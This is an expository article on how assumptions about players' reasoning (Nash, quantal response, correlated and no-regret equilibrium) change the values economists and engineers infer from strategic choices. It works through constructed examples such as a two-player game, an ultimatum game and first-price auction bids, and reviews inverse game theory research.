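# How equilibrium assumptions change the values inferred from strategic behaviour

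## Why reading values from behaviour needs an assumption about reasoning

Inferring values from strategic behaviour means using what people did to estimate how much they wanted each possible result, when the result also depended on other people. Economists do this to estimate what bidders are willing to pay or what profit a firm expects from entering a market, and engineers do it to work out what another driver wants. But people's choices in these situations also depend on what they expect others to do, and people make mistakes. Analysts therefore have to assume something about those expectations and mistakes to infer the values, and different assumptions can lead to different values from the same recorded choices.

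The ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, is a simple case. One player, the proposer, offers another player, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that half is also a sensible offer for a proposer who cares only about money and expects responders to turn down less. He constructed six types of proposer from two sets of values and three sets of beliefs, and worked out what each would offer. With 12 dollars to divide, the offers come to this:

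| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Wants only own money | Cares equally about both shares (maximises their product) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an even split | 3 | 6 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an even split | 6 | 6 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 only for the whole sum | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half, and the low offer of 3 dollars is hardly easier to interpret. The three proposers in the middle column have identical values, yet one offers half as much as the other two. Measuring generosity by the size of the offer would therefore rank three equally selfish people differently. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, trace the ambiguity to the traditional prediction that proposers will offer the smallest possible amount.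 That prediction assumes both that proposers care only about their own money and that they expect nobody to refuse a positive offer. A generous offer shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

A driver who gives way presents the same puzzle. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) scored drivers who turned left across the path of cars going straight, with positive scores for cooperative driving and negative ones for competitive driving. Drivers who yielded averaged 0.19, on the cooperative side. But at the start of these encounters the turning car was on average 7.44 seconds from the point where the paths crossed, and the other car only 1.81 seconds. It takes no great kindness to give way to someone who will be there more than five seconds earlier. (Some of the drivers who went first scored 0.27, higher than those who yielded, so the score plainly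 depends on more than who went first.)

The inferred values also depend on which explanations a model allows, so the same act of yielding can be read as goodwill in one model and caution in another. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) sorts drivers by the weight they put on other drivers' rewards. An altruist puts all the weight there, a prosocial driver half, an egoist none, and a competitive driver a negative weight. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020) instead simulates aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and the cautious driver is the one who slows down and merges behind.

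### Games, beliefs and best responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes, judged by the players' own preferences, that perhaps none of them intended. A game in this sense consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much the player wants that outcome, and it need not be money. If a proposer dislikes taking more than the other person gets, her payoff already includes that dislike, so "value" and "payoff" mean the same thing here.

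A player's belief is the set of probabilities she assigns to what the others will do. Given a belief, each of her actions has an expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by those probabilities. Her best response is the action with the highest expected payoff. She may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each of her actions. For example, a footballer might shoot penalties to the left 60% of the time so that goalkeepers cannot rely on either side. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every player best-responds to what the others actually do. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the canonical solution of a game.

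### Choosing alone and choosing among others

If someone chooses tea over coffee, and nothing about either is uncertain, we can infer that she wants tea at least as much as coffee. The only assumption we need about her reasoning is that she picks what she wants. Even then, as Manski (2006) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, a choice shows only that the person likes the chosen action at least as well as every other one available. It doesn't show how she ranks the actions she rejected.

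Choices depend on beliefs whenever outcomes are uncertain, with or without other players. Manski's example is the decision to stay in education. One study of college students' choice of subject assumed that they expect to earn the average income of an earlier cohort in the same subject. Another, on college enrolment, assumed that young people know the process that actually generates incomes, given their sex, ability and armed forces status. If young people ignore their own ability when they form expectations, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they do not care how much schooling pays.

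An analyst who studies how people carry umbrellas can look up how often it rains, which doesn't depend on the umbrellas, and assume, rightly or wrongly, that people know it. In a game, a player is uncertain about somebody else's choice, which depends on that person's payoffs and on what that person expects of her. The analyst then needs an account of how the two players' beliefs fit together, which an equilibrium concept supplies. Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, describe the difference in terms of choice sets. They point out that revealed preference analysis requires the analyst to know which options a person had, and that in a strategic setting these depend on the decisions of others.

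Proposers' choices can be tested for consistency without assuming equilibrium. One bargaining model assumes only that people like any change that raises everyone's payoff and raises no one else's by more than their own, and that proposers know this about responders. Under these assumptions, a proposer's choices across many ultimatum games should never imply that she prefers one division to a second and the second to the first. In an experiment testing this, 69 of 83 proposers had no violations, which is good evidence that most were following some stable ranking of offers. That ranking doesn't measure their values, though, because it also reflects how likely they thought each offer was to be accepted. A proposer who ranks an even split highly may like even splits or may fear refusal. Even this test required some restriction on proposers' beliefs.

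### Ann and Ben

A constructed example shows exactly how the values inferred from behaviour depend on the assumption about reasoning. Ann chooses between U and D, and at the same time Ben chooses between L and R. The analyst knows three of Ann's four payoffs and none of Ben's. Ann's unknown payoff, x, is how much she values the outcome in which she plays U and Ben plays L.

| Ann's payoff | Ben plays L | Ben plays R |
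|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | x | 0 |
| Ann plays D | 2 | 4 |

The two play many times, and the analyst records how often each combination occurs:

| Observed frequency | Ben plays L | Ben plays R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Ann plays D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

These frequencies are exact, as if they came from an unlimited sample, so they contain no statistical error. The remaining problem is identification, which in Manski's account concerns what one could conclude from such a sample.

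Suppose Ann believes that Ben will play L with probability b. Playing U then gives her x with probability b and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is bx. Playing D gives her 2 with probability b and 4 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 2b + 4(1 − b) = 4 − 2b.

If Ann always chose the better action she would play only U or only D, except when the two were exactly equal. Real choices are less tidy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought into game theory a family of statistical models in which people choose better actions more often but not always. In the most common version, the logit, a number λ, the precision, governs how sharply choice responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 Ann chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit she approaches a perfect best response. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a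 structural model for estimation*, write the rule as a ratio: the probability of one action divided by that of another equals the exponential of λ times the difference in their expected payoffs. With p for the frequency with which Ann plays U, this gives

p / (1 − p) = exp( λ[bx − 2b − 4(1 − b)] )

and, after taking logarithms,

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = λ[bx − 2b − 4(1 − b)].

Dividing by λ and solving for x yields

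**x = [4 − 2b + ln( p / (1 − p) ) / λ] / b.**

The part without the logarithm, (4 − 2b)/b, is the value of x at which Ann would be indifferent between her two actions. The logarithm adjusts this value for how often she plays each one. She plays U only 30% of the time, so ln(0.30/0.70) is about −0.85 and x must lie below the point of indifference. It lies further below when λ is smaller, because a less precise chooser needs a larger difference in payoffs to favour one action this strongly. For any λ above about 0.21, the more confident Ann is that Ben will play L, the smaller the x that explains her behaviour. U can pay off only against L, so if she expected L most of the time and still seldom played U, she cannot have valued the outcome of U against L very much.

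This single equation has three unknowns, x, b and λ, and p is the only term in it that the record supplies. The analyst also knows that Ben plays L 60% of the time, but this bears on x only if Ann knows it too, at least approximately, and the record doesn't show what she knows.

A further difficulty is that precision, λ, is measured in inverse units of payoff, so doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves behaviour unchanged, as Bland and Turocy point out. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) explains that a very rational player in a game with low stakes looks just like an erratic player in a game with high stakes. The paper avoids this problem by fixing the overall size of the payoffs in advance. In Ann's game the known payoffs of 0, 2 and 4 already fix the scale, but even an analyst who knows b still has only one equation for both x and λ, so a change in one can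 offset a change in the other.

Most behavioural assumptions amount to a choice of b and λ. Nash equilibrium makes λ infinite and sets b to how often Ben actually plays L. Quantal response equilibrium also has Ann's belief correct, but λ can be finite. In level-k reasoning, people think only a few steps ahead, and b is Ann's guess about how a less sophisticated Ben would play, which can be far from 0.60.

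Once Ann's belief b is fixed, however she arrived at it, her choice is like a bet on the weather, because b captures everything about the other player that matters to her decision. Analysts use this when they substitute observed frequencies for beliefs, which splits a game into a separate decision problem for each player. This shortcut is convenient, but Bland and Turocy find that it gives systematically different results from solving for the equilibrium on the same data, and that the differences can be stark in games where equilibrium play involves randomising.

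It also explains why the analyst can learn something about x without knowing what Ben wants. Ben's payoffs affect Ann's choice only through her belief about him. The analyst can therefore ignore those payoffs when inferring b from Ben's observed play, but may need them when b comes from a theory of what Ann thinks a person in Ben's position would do.

The equation does not work for correlated equilibrium, which assumes that each player gets a suggested action from a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and that nobody gains by departing from the suggestion. Ann's belief about Ben then changes with the action suggested to her, so a single b is not enough, and the analyst has to use the joint frequencies in the table. These contain information that each player's separate frequencies do not. U and L occur together 25% of the time, but would do so only 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the time if Ann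 and Ben chose independently.

### Where the question arose

Economists first studied how to infer preferences from behaviour by considering shoppers. In papers from 1938 and 1948, Paul Samuelson showed that a consumer's purchases at several sets of prices and incomes restrict what the same consumer would buy at others. This became revealed preference theory. Manski calls it more a thought experiment than a practical proposal, because researchers rarely have such records for one person. Daniel McFadden's 1974 work needed only one choice from each of many people, along with assumptions about how preferences vary among them.

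Structural econometrics, which estimates the parameters of an explicit model of how people decide, extended the question to games. A standard case is market entry, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) sets out for two firms. A firm that stays out earns nothing, and one that enters earns an amount that depends on the market, on whether its rival also enters, and on factors the analyst cannot see. Some payoffs allow more than one equilibrium. For instance, either firm could be alone in the market, and then the theory does not predict which one enters. Elie Tamer in 2003, and Federico Ciliberto and Tamer in 2009, showed how to learn about the payoffs without assuming which equilibrium the firms settle on. This approach may give only a range of values, called an identified set, where a stronger assumption would give a single number.

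Computer scientists came to the problem from robotics and machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from the behaviour of a single agent over time. From 2010, researchers extended it to several agents who interact. Inverse game theory, which Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers named in 2015, looks for payoffs that would make observed play an equilibrium. Without further restrictions, far too many payoffs fit, and Goktas and colleagues note that payoffs of zero everywhere always do.

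Their comparison of earlier methods shows little agreement about which assumption to make. Three methods for one-shot games assumed correlated equilibrium. Among those for games that unfold over time, one assumed Nash equilibrium, two assumed quantal response and the earliest assumed that the agents cooperate. Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, observed that nearly all earlier work treated the data as some kind of equilibrium play, although real interactions may fluctuate and never settle. When they have a sequence of moves, they assume only that each player roughly improves on its own last move, and they applied this to the advertising budgets of Coca-Cola and Pepsi. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) also avoids assuming equilibrium. It lets the observer pay the players and send them signals, and assumes only that the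 players learn by a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single action would have.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole set of payoffs that could explain the observed play, rather than choosing one answer. Someone with a particular use in mind can narrow the set afterwards, for example by adding that the game is symmetric. But the set still depends on an equilibrium assumption, because it includes payoffs only if the observed play is an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with those payoffs.

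## Inferring values under Nash equilibrium

Assuming Nash equilibrium supplies two of the three unknowns in Ann's equation. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines the concept using lists of strategies, with one strategy per player. One list counters another if each strategy in the first gives its player the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. In equilibrium, neither Ann nor Ben could gain by changing how often they play each action while the other's frequencies stay the same.

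An analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium assumes that Ann best-responds to her belief about what Ben will do, that this belief matches what Ben actually does, and that she and Ben choose independently. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, identify what players could know that would be enough for equilibrium to follow. They treat a mixed strategy as other players' uncertainty, not as deliberate randomising. The 30% for U is therefore the probability Ben gives to Ann choosing U, and Ann may have a definite reason for each choice. With two players, it is enough that each knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's belief. With three or more, the conditions also require that the players' beliefs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone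 knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that those beliefs differ only because the players have different information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. They are still demanding, since they require Ann to know Ben's payoffs, which the analyst does not know.

### Solving for Ann's payoff

Since Ann plays both U and D, a best-responding Ann must be indifferent between them. If her belief is correct, b is 0.6, and

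0.6x = 2(0.6) + 4(0.4) = 2.8, so **x = 4.67**.

This is the earlier formula with λ infinite, which removes the logarithm containing the frequency with which Ann plays U. The analyst therefore infers Ann's payoff entirely from Ben's behaviour, and would still have concluded that x is 4.67 if Ann had played U 90% of the time instead of 30%.

The analyst can use Ann's frequencies to infer Ben's relative payoffs. Ben also plays both of his actions, so he must be indifferent too, given that Ann plays U 30% of the time. His gain from choosing L over R when she plays U must therefore be 7/3 of his gain from choosing R over L when she plays D. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's frequencies keep the other indifferent, so a rise in Ann's payoff should change Ben's behaviour but not hers.

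Real players respond to their own payoffs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, re-examined an experiment by Jack Ochs in which one player's payoff for a single outcome was 1, 4 or 9, with all other payoffs fixed. In equilibrium, that player should choose the action leading to the outcome half the time in all three games. Ochs's subjects chose it more often when it paid more, even though they played 56 to 64 rounds. So Ann's 30% very probably contains information about x that is not used in the Nash calculation.

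The resulting error can be large. Goeree and colleagues also ran a game in which each player had a safe action, paying 200 or 160, and a risky one, paying 370 or 10. In equilibrium the column players would take the risky action 53% of the time, but they took it 35% of the time. An analyst who knew all the row player's payoffs except the 370, and solved for it as we solved for x, would get about 281. Goeree and colleagues explain behaviour in this game by noisy choice combined with risk aversion, which makes players value a large prize at less than its face amount. If they are right, an answer below 370 is partly correct about how much players value the prize, though it is wrong about the money.

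### Reading values from auction bids

Economists have applied Nash inversion most often to auctions. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, N bidders each submit one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. In the standard model, each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The analyst observes the bids and tries to infer the values from them.

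Consider a bidder with value v who bids b. (In this formula b is a bid. Her belief is now G, the distribution of a single rival's bid, with density g.) She beats one rival with probability G(b) and all N − 1 of them with probability G(b)^(N−1), so her expected profit is

(v − b) G(b)^(N−1).

At the best bid, a small increase neither raises nor lowers this. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(v − b)(N − 1) G(b)^(N−2) g(b) = G(b)^(N−1).

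The left side is what she gains from bidding slightly more, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the profit from a win. The right side is what the increase costs her, since she pays more in all the cases where she would have won anyway. Dividing through gives

**v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1) g(b)].**

Everything on the right is observable if bidders' beliefs are correct, because G is then the distribution of bids in the data. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, proved that the bids and the number of bidders determine the distribution of values without any assumption about its shape. Their method estimates G and g from the bids, uses the formula to calculate the value implied by each bid, and estimates the distribution from those values. The method assumes that bidders behave as if they had solved for the equilibrium bidding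 rule, but the analyst never has to solve for it. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, describe this rule as the solution to a complicated differential equation.

If three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 30, each bids two thirds of her value in equilibrium, so bids are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Then G(b) is b/20, g(b) is 1/20, and their ratio is b. The formula becomes v = b + b/2, so a bid of 16 implies a value of 24. Bidding 16 is the best this bidder can do. She wins 64% of the time and makes 8 when she wins, for an expected profit of 5.12, while bidding 15 or 17 would earn her about 5.06.

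Now suppose that everyone bids 0.8 of her value. Bids are spread evenly between 0 and 24, the ratio of G to g is still b, and the analyst still multiplies every bid by 1.5. The person who bid 16 now has a value of 20, but the analyst infers 24. Every inferred value is 20% too high. The analyst could not detect this from the bids, because people with values between 0 and 36 would make exactly the same bids in equilibrium.

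The direction of the error is realistic. Bajari and Hortacsu report that bids in laboratory first-price auctions tend to exceed the equilibrium prediction, and a common explanation is risk aversion. If a bidder's satisfaction from a profit is that profit raised to the power θ, with θ below 1 for a risk-averse bidder, the formula becomes v = b + θG(b)/[(N − 1)g(b)]. With θ at one half, the bid of 16 gives 16 + 0.5 × 8 = 20, which is the true value, and bidding 0.8 of value turns out to be equilibrium behaviour after all. The same bids therefore fit two Nash equilibria, one among risk-neutral bidders with values up to 36 and one among risk-averse bidders with values up to 30. Bajari and Hortacsu also suggest that some subjects may get a thrill from winning. In that case the extra amount belongs in the value of winning, though not in the value of the object. (When they tested the method on experimental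 auctions with known values, a version that let bidders differ from one another did quite well.)

### Why the answer is often a set

The analyst could infer a single number in Ann's game only because he already knew three of her four payoffs. If he knew none of them, he could infer from her indifference only that she gains two thirds as much by playing U instead of D against L as she does by playing D instead of U against R. Any payoffs that meet this condition would fit, including four equal payoffs, since someone who does not care about the outcome is always best-responding. Adding a fixed amount to both of Ann's payoffs in the column where Ben plays L would also preserve the fit, because she cannot affect which column she is in.

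The analyst learns less from actions Ann never takes than from actions she sometimes takes. Suppose Ben played L 60% of the time. If Ann never played U, the analyst would learn only that U is no better for her than D, so x is at most 4.67. If she always played U, x would be at least 4.67. If Ben never played L, Ann's choice would not depend on x, so the analyst could learn nothing about x from it.

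A different difficulty arises when a game has several equilibria and the data mix them. As Nash pointed out, equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs, except in two-person games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If all the data come from one equilibrium, the analyst can infer values from it without knowing what the others are. But suppose that Ben, like Ann, prefers the combinations U with L and D with R, so that both are equilibria as long as x is at least 2. If 60% of pairs have settled on the first and 40% on the second, an analyst who looks only at Ben's overall frequency sees him play L 60% of the time and Ann use both actions, and concludes again that x is 4.67. That conclusion assumes Ann is indifferent, but no player in her role is. Those who play U know that they will meet L, so their behaviour shows only that x is at least 2. The analyst could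 detect the mistake from the joint frequencies, because U would never occur with R.

Barbara and colleagues worked out how much data it takes to estimate the set of possible payoffs (the feasible payoff set), and found that for exact equilibria no amount is enough in general. If Ann never plays U, x can be anything up to 4.67, but if she plays it once in a million rounds, x must be exactly 4.67. A record of ten thousand rounds would almost certainly look the same in both cases, so it couldn't show which set is correct. A finite amount of data is enough if every action that a player uses has some minimum probability, because a long enough record will then almost certainly contain it.

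It also becomes solvable if the analyst assumes only approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some amount α by switching. In Ann's case, an α of 0.3 widens the answer from 4.67 to a range from 3.00 to 5.38. The range extends further below 4.67 than above it because Ann plays D more often than U, so her own frequency now counts for something. The data requirement grows in proportion to

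(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

where n is the number of actions each player has, ε is the error the analyst will accept in the set, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the data needed, and halving α doubles it. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate when ε is small, and that a very simple one achieves it: take the observed frequencies at face value and keep every payoff matrix for which they form an approximate equilibrium.

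### Choosing one answer from imperfect play

Analysts who want a single estimate from data that fit no equilibrium exactly need a measure of how badly candidate payoffs fit. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, propose adding up what each player could have gained, under the candidate payoffs, by switching to a best response while the others stayed put. They average this sum over the observations and choose the payoffs that minimise the average. The sum is zero only when the observed play is an equilibrium. The analyst must again fix the scale of the payoffs, for instance by making the unknown parameters add up to one, because otherwise setting every payoff to zero would always minimise the average.

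Feik and colleagues tested this on simulated games in which 20 competing firms chose how much to sell in 7 markets. They computed the true equilibria of 50 such games, added random noise to the firms' quantities, and compared their method with an older, established method that requires only that no firm could profit from a *small* change in its quantities. Without noise, both methods predicted behaviour in new conditions almost perfectly. Once the noise reached about 5% of the size of the quantities, the older method's errors rose sharply, and at high noise they increased with more data. Feik and colleagues attribute this to the way the older method can reduce its apparent error by flattening the estimated payoffs. This makes firms seem to have little reason to prefer one quantity to another, and so moves the estimates back towards the trivial solution in which firms are indifferent between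 all outcomes.

The new method deteriorated much more gradually, but the noise in this test was random. If all the firms had erred in the same direction, as the overbidders did, a better measure of fit might not have helped. The new method also has no advantage in games like Ann and Ben's. Feik and colleagues show that the two measures are identical when a player's expected payoff is a straight-line function of her own choice, as Ann's is of her probability of playing U. They also warn that a model can predict perfectly and still have the wrong parameters, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know the values themselves.

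### How well the premises hold

Experimenters can test best response by asking people what they expect others to do and checking whether their choices fit. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven such studies, in which people best-responded to their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The highest figure comes from games with two actions, where choosing at random would produce a best response half the time. The lowest comes from *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), which used 14 games with three actions per player and found that stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices did. The most favourable evidence for equilibrium itself comes from Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*. Subjects played ten games once each, and 70.2%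 of their actions were the equilibrium ones, rising to 78% in games where the players' payoffs always added up to the same total.

Even 78% is a problem for exact inversion, because it infers values from the remainder as well, even if those choices are mistakes. Suppose Ann's true x is 3 and she correctly expects L 60% of the time. U is then worth 1.8 to her and D is worth 2.8, so she should never play U. If she plays it 30% of the time by mistake, the Nash analyst sees her use both actions, concludes that she is indifferent and reports an x of 4.67 instead of 3.

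Wolff and Folli doubt that people simply ignore their beliefs. In their main experiment, 55 participants tried to pick a different box, out of four, from the one an earlier participant had picked. They best-responded to their stated beliefs about 68% of the time, and did so no more often when shown more of the earlier choices, up to all 360. Wolff and Folli favour the explanation that people have no single settled belief, and form one when they choose and another when the experimenter asks. In a follow-up experiment, many participants gave a different answer when asked again after seven seconds.

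Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, found the same instability in games with two players and two actions each, similar to Ann and Ben's. Their subjects stated a belief five times for the same game, with no feedback in between, and the average subject's answers spanned 23 percentage points. If Ann's belief varied that much around 0.60, the x that makes her indifferent would range from 3.59 to 6.25. The subjects understood how their opponents' behaviour changed from one game to another, and they more often chose the action that was better given their beliefs. But those beliefs were also biased, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

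Players' choices are easier to keep independent in a laboratory, where subjects can choose in separate cubicles against changing opponents. Ann and Ben's joint frequencies showed that their choices were clearly not independent. Correlated equilibrium does not require the independence assumption.

### The defence from experience

Much of this evidence comes from people who are new to the game. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied games that subjects played only once. In each game, behaviour matched Nash equilibrium well under one set of payoffs but not under another. Defenders of the assumption reply that professional bidders have more opportunity to learn. Bajari and Hortacsu note that the same firms bid to supply electricity every day, and that people in such markets could learn the distribution of rival bids from past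 auctions, much as an econometrician would. If they do, their beliefs will become roughly correct even if they never work out the equilibrium.

This is a reasonable argument for markets where bidders see all past bids. But in many procurement auctions they see only the winning bid or a rough summary, partly because full disclosure would make collusion easier. Bajari and Hortacsu also concede that there is very little evidence that better data on past bids changes how people bid. Ochs's subjects had dozens of rounds to learn and still responded to their own payoffs in a way that Nash equilibrium rules out.

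Players also need an incentive to learn, and that incentive can be weak exactly where the inferred values are most wrong. In the earlier auction, where everyone bids 0.8 of her value, a bidder whose value is 20 bids 16 and earns 1.78 on average. Her best reply to the others is to bid 13.33, which would earn her 2.06. She loses about 0.28 per auction, or 1.4% of what the object is worth to her, and might well never notice. An analyst who assumes that she has corrected this mistake overestimates her value by 4.

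## Inferring values under correlated equilibrium and no-regret play

Ben plays L in 83% of the rounds in which Ann plays U, but in only 50% of those in which she plays D. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows this kind of dependence.

The usual illustration of correlated equilibrium is a traffic light. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can go or wait. This game is called Chicken, and the payoffs below (row driver's first) come from a laboratory version in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2021).

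| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes** | 100, 100 | 600, 200 |
| **Waits** | 200, 600 | 500, 500 |

Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each gets green half the time. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so she earns 600 by going and 500 by waiting. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so she earns 200 by waiting and 100 by going. Neither gains by disobeying, and each averages 400. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes half the time, independently of the other, and averages only 350. If the light instead shows red to both drivers a third of the time, and green to each driver alone a third of the time, the average rises to 433. A driver who sees red then thinks the other is as likely to go as to wait, so she expects 350 whether she obeys or not.

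In general, let φ(j, s) be how often a player takes action j while the others do s, and let u be her payoff. The pattern is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every action j and every alternative k,

**Σ φ(j, s) [u(j, s) − u(k, s)] ≥ 0,**

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. Each inequality covers only the rounds in which the player took action j, and requires that she would not have done better on average by taking k in all of them. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which φ is simply the players' separate frequencies multiplied together.

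### Ann's payoff becomes a range

Ann has two actions and therefore two inequalities. In the rounds where she plays U, D must not be better:

0.25(x − 2) + 0.05(0 − 4) ≥ 0, so **x ≥ 2.8**.

In the rounds where she plays D, U must not be better:

0.35(2 − x) + 0.35(4 − 0) ≥ 0, so **x ≤ 6**.

Each bound comes from the earlier indifference formula, (4 − 2b)/b, with the belief b equal to 0.83 for the rounds with U and 0.50 for the rounds with D. If Ann and Ben had chosen independently with the same overall frequencies, b would be 0.60 in both cases, and both bounds would be 4.67. The width of the range therefore comes entirely from the correlation. The constraint on Ben's payoffs loosens in the same way. His gain from matching U with L had to be 7/3 times his gain from matching D with R under Nash equilibrium, but can be anywhere from 1.4 to 7 times as large under correlated equilibrium.

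Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so an analyst who assumes only correlated equilibrium infers a range that includes the true value whenever the Nash assumption is correct, but her estimate is less precise. For example, the outcome of D against R is worth 4 to Ann, and the Nash estimate implies that she prefers U against L. Under correlated equilibrium, the value of U against L could be anywhere from 2.8 to 6, so she might prefer either outcome.

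The weaker assumption also works for data that mix several equilibria. When some pairs had settled on U with L and others on D with R, the Nash calculation wrongly returned 4.67. For the same pooled data, the first inequality gives x ≥ 2 and the second gives no upper limit, which is exactly what those players' behaviour shows. This works because an average of correlated equilibria of one game is also a correlated equilibrium, while an average of Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium.

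The assumption can still be inconsistent with the data. If Ben had played L less often when Ann played U than when she played D, the lower bound would have exceeded the upper bound, and no value of x would have fitted the play.

### From inequalities to an algorithm

For given frequencies, the inequalities are linear in the payoffs, so an analyst can use linear programming, a standard and fast technique, to find payoffs that satisfy them. Goktas and colleagues list Kuleshov and Schrijvers's 2015 method for correlated equilibrium among those that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

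A player with ten actions can deviate by following any of ten billion rules for replacing each suggested action with some other, which could be too many to check, but there are only 90 ways of switching one particular action for another. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) shows that the gain from the best rule is at most the number of actions times the gain from the best single switch. If no single switch benefits the player, no rule does, so 90 inequalities are enough.

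Many payoffs usually remain consistent with the observed play. Waugh and colleagues, who first published their approach in 2011, therefore choose a prediction of behaviour instead of a set of payoffs. They assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as the time and distance of a route to work, with unknown weights. They consider only predictions that, whatever the weights are, would leave players with no more regret than the observed play does, where regret is the most a player could gain by deviating. This holds for the true weights too, so the players would have no reason to prefer their actual behaviour to the predicted behaviour.

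Waugh and colleagues choose the prediction with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, from those that pass this test. It adds no pattern beyond what the constraints require, and they prove that it has the smallest worst-case prediction error. The method is useful for forecasting traffic but less useful for learning how much drivers mind a longer journey, because it doesn't need to determine this to make a forecast.

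Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, object that this approach imposes the equilibrium inequalities on the observed frequencies without fitting an equilibrium distribution to them. In a two-by-two coordination game, the correlated equilibria form a solid with five corners, whose positions depend on the payoffs. Any equilibrium is a weighted average of the corners, so Aguirre Salazar and colleagues search for the payoffs and weights that make the observed actions most likely. Their method makes better statistical use of a small sample, but it cannot narrow Ann's range. Every x from 2.8 to 6 allows an equilibrium that reproduces her and Ben's frequencies exactly, provided that Ben's payoffs are also within their limits, so all of these values make the observed actions equally likely.

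### Players who learn from regret

Play can become correlated without an outside signal, because people who face each other repeatedly share a history, and if both respond to it, their actions tend to move together. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that one simple way of responding leads to correlated equilibrium. After each round, a player works out how much more she would have earned so far if she had played a different action every time she played her current one. She switches to that action with a probability proportional to the gain, and never switches to one that would have earned less. If everyone does this, the frequencies with which each combination of actions is played approach the set of correlated equilibria. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium they approach.

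A player can make do with an even cruder comparison, between what she earned and what she would have earned by always playing the best single action. Over T rounds, her average regret is

regret = (1/T) [ maxₖ Σₜ u(k, sₜ) − Σₜ u(jₜ, sₜ) ],

where jₜ is what she did in round t and sₜ is what the others did. Many learning algorithms push this towards zero or below. When every player's regret does so, the frequencies of play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by committing to one action before seeing any suggestion. Hardly any proof is needed, since a player's regret is by definition what the best such commitment would have gained her against the recorded play.

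With two actions, the coarse condition is the same as the full one, because committing to D changes only the rounds in which Ann would have played U. With three or more actions it is weaker, because a player can go on misusing one action as long as her other choices keep her average above what any single action would have earned. More payoffs therefore satisfy the coarse condition than the full one.

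In 2015, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos estimated how much advertisers in online auctions value a click by assuming that the advertisers have low regret. Search engines sell advertising space in a rapid series of auctions, and it is unclear whether bidders reach an equilibrium, or which one. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, point out that low regret is the safer assumption, because players in any Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium also have low regret.

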